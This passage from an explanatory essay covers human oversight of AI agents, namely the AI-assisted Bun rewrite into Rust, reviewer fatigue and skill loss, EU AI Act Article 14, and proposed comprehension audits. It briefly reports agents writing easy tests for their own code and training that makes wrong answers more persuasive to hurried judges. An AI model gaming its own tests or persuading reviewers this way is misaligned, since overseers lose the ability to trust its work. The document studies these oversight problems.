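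He merged the translation once it had passed the whole test suite on all six types of computer the project supports and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. By July, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, one line checked a condition and updated a list. The line always ran in Zig, but in Rust it ran only in the version that developers use for testing, so the finished product never updated the list. A reviewer who looked only for unfamiliar code would probably have passed that line.

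Further faults appeared after the first public release in Rust, version 1.4.0. The notes for the next version, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026), list 202 fixed issues and label at least 13 of them as regressions in 1.4.0, meaning things that had worked before. The translation may not have caused all of these regressions, because version 1.4.0 also contained other changes.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, objects to the reliance on tests. He asks why the old code had so many bugs if the test suite is good enough to validate a million lines that nobody reviewed. The same suite had missed those bugs. "Nobody reviewed" is an exaggeration, given the AI reviewers and Sumner's own reading. But Kelley is right that a test suite covers only the behaviour people thought to test, and the 19 faults confirm that this one had gaps.

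The objection does not show that the translation was a mistake. The old code had relied on the same tests, and the new version fixed 128 known bugs, including one that leaked several gigabytes of memory over a long series of builds. Prisma, a software company that put the translation into production, found that it behaved better than the previous stable release. Prisma still thought people needed to review the translated code and audit the parts where Rust's usual memory checks do not apply.

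Time was the main limit here. The new code followed the old code so closely that anyone who understood one could understand the other, and the old program was a standard for what the new one should do. Few AI projects have such a standard. If an agent builds something new, somebody has to decide what the tests should require, and an agent that writes its own tests may write easy ones, as in the coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues.

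### How supervising agents could weaken the supervisor

Reviewers who approve work without examining it may also lose the ability to examine it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design and prolonged use of current AI agents cause this kind of decline.

One argument is that an agent's user has to follow a plan with many steps, produced faster than anyone can read it, while answering repeated requests for permission. Users tire of these requests and begin to approve them automatically. Since the agent usually needs no correction, they also get less practice at the underlying task and lose track of what the agent is doing, so they are badly prepared to take over when something goes wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an irony of automation, because the more reliable a machine becomes, the less ready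 its operator is when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make matters worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and the next version of the agent will produce more of them. Wen and colleagues' experiment supports part of this, since training on hurried judges' approval made wrong answers more convincing.

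The evidence for a loss of skill is more mixed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, reviews other people's studies. In one, experienced developers who supervised coding agents treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that people take shortcuts, but the developers may still have been able to judge the code when they tried. In another, people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. Mitchell and colleagues call this evidence initial, and writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent.

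In randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs. On average, they did not work significantly faster. Reviewers need these skills. But the experiments tested people learning something new, so they show that AI can prevent a skill from developing, not that experts lose skills they already have. To test whether experts lose skills, researchers would need to measure the same reviewers' unaided performance before and after months of supervising agents.

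Some people at AI companies describe a loss of understanding. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more, and an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and they don't understand why. These remarks show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. Agents are also changing quickly, so habits that suit one generation may not suit the next. These are good reasons to doubt that people will adapt automatically, but they do not rule out that training or better design could help.

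Mitchell and colleagues suggest many such measures. Reviewers could take regular breaks, do some work without AI and record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, although recording it first did not help the physicians who received bad advice about heart sounds. Employers could also make sure the people who approve an agent's work do not benefit from approving it.

Another suggestion is to plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. This measures review much more directly than a revert rate does. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, they are probably missing about 40% of similar real ones. The method can detect reviewers who are tired or rushed. But somebody has to understand an error to plant it, so the method cannot measure how well reviewers would catch errors that nobody in the organization would recognize. It also involves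 watching employees closely, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the results to judge people's performance.

### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and lending. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or stop it, and to stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much.

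The law thus treats noticing an anomaly and interpreting an output as separate abilities, and an overseer needs both. A bank employee might notice that a system is suddenly rejecting twice as many loan applications. To decide whether to override it, the employee also has to work out whether the system has developed a fault or responded correctly to a change in the applicants.

Article 14 mainly regulates design, so a company could provide good oversight tools and still give its staff too many cases to use them properly. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act does not clearly specify how much understanding an overseer needs. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticise governance rules in general, which list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it for every decision.

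Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people at AI companies understand the work they approve. Existing figures do not measure this. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic publish information on how often people have to intervene in their agents' research, but a person may intervene because a program failed, without having read any of the research.

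In a *comprehension audit*, independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of research or development, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. The auditors would work inside the company for months, with access to its code and documents. They would choose some pieces of work at random and others because of warning signs, such as a fall in the number of review comments. After studying a piece of work, they would call its contributors to a meeting at short notice, so nobody had time to learn the answers.

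The meeting would resemble the oral examination of a doctoral thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use software to find and display material but not to produce answers. No single person would have to know everything, but for each important aspect at least one of them would have to answer adequately. The auditors would try to establish what the contributors understood when they approved the work, and would then give one of these results:

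| Result | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Somebody understands every aspect the auditors examined | Work continues |
| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a less critical part | The team has to close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | There is a serious gap in an important part | The company pauses the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use |
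| Unable to assess | The meeting does not happen in time | The same restrictions as a failure, until it does |

The pause after a failure would last until the auditors verified that the team had fixed the problem. If a group failed repeatedly, it would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Contributors could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in force during the appeal. The company would not be allowed to punish individuals for a poor result, since that would encourage them to hide what they did not know.

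The auditors could examine only a small sample. If a fraction f of all contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. If only one in 1,000 would fail, 17 audits have less than a 2% chance of including a failing contribution. The audits are therefore much better suited to detecting a general loss of understanding in a company than to finding one dangerous piece of work.

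No company has tried the proposal yet. Suitable auditors are scarce, and those who depend on an AI company for money or access might hesitate to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues recommend a pilot in which failures have no binding consequences.

Even a perfect audit would test only whether people understand their work, and a team could fully understand a change that makes a model more dangerous. The audit would also excuse contributors from explaining a model's inner workings beyond what is normal in the field. This exemption is reasonable, because nobody could pass without it, but it leaves out much of what makes AI systems hard to predict.

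If an AI system made a valuable improvement that none of its developers could explain, the team would fail the audit and the company would have to hold the improvement back. The audit would act as a restriction, with the same drawback as a rule that would have prevented AlphaGo from playing Move 37. However, the company could release the improvement once someone learned enough to explain it.
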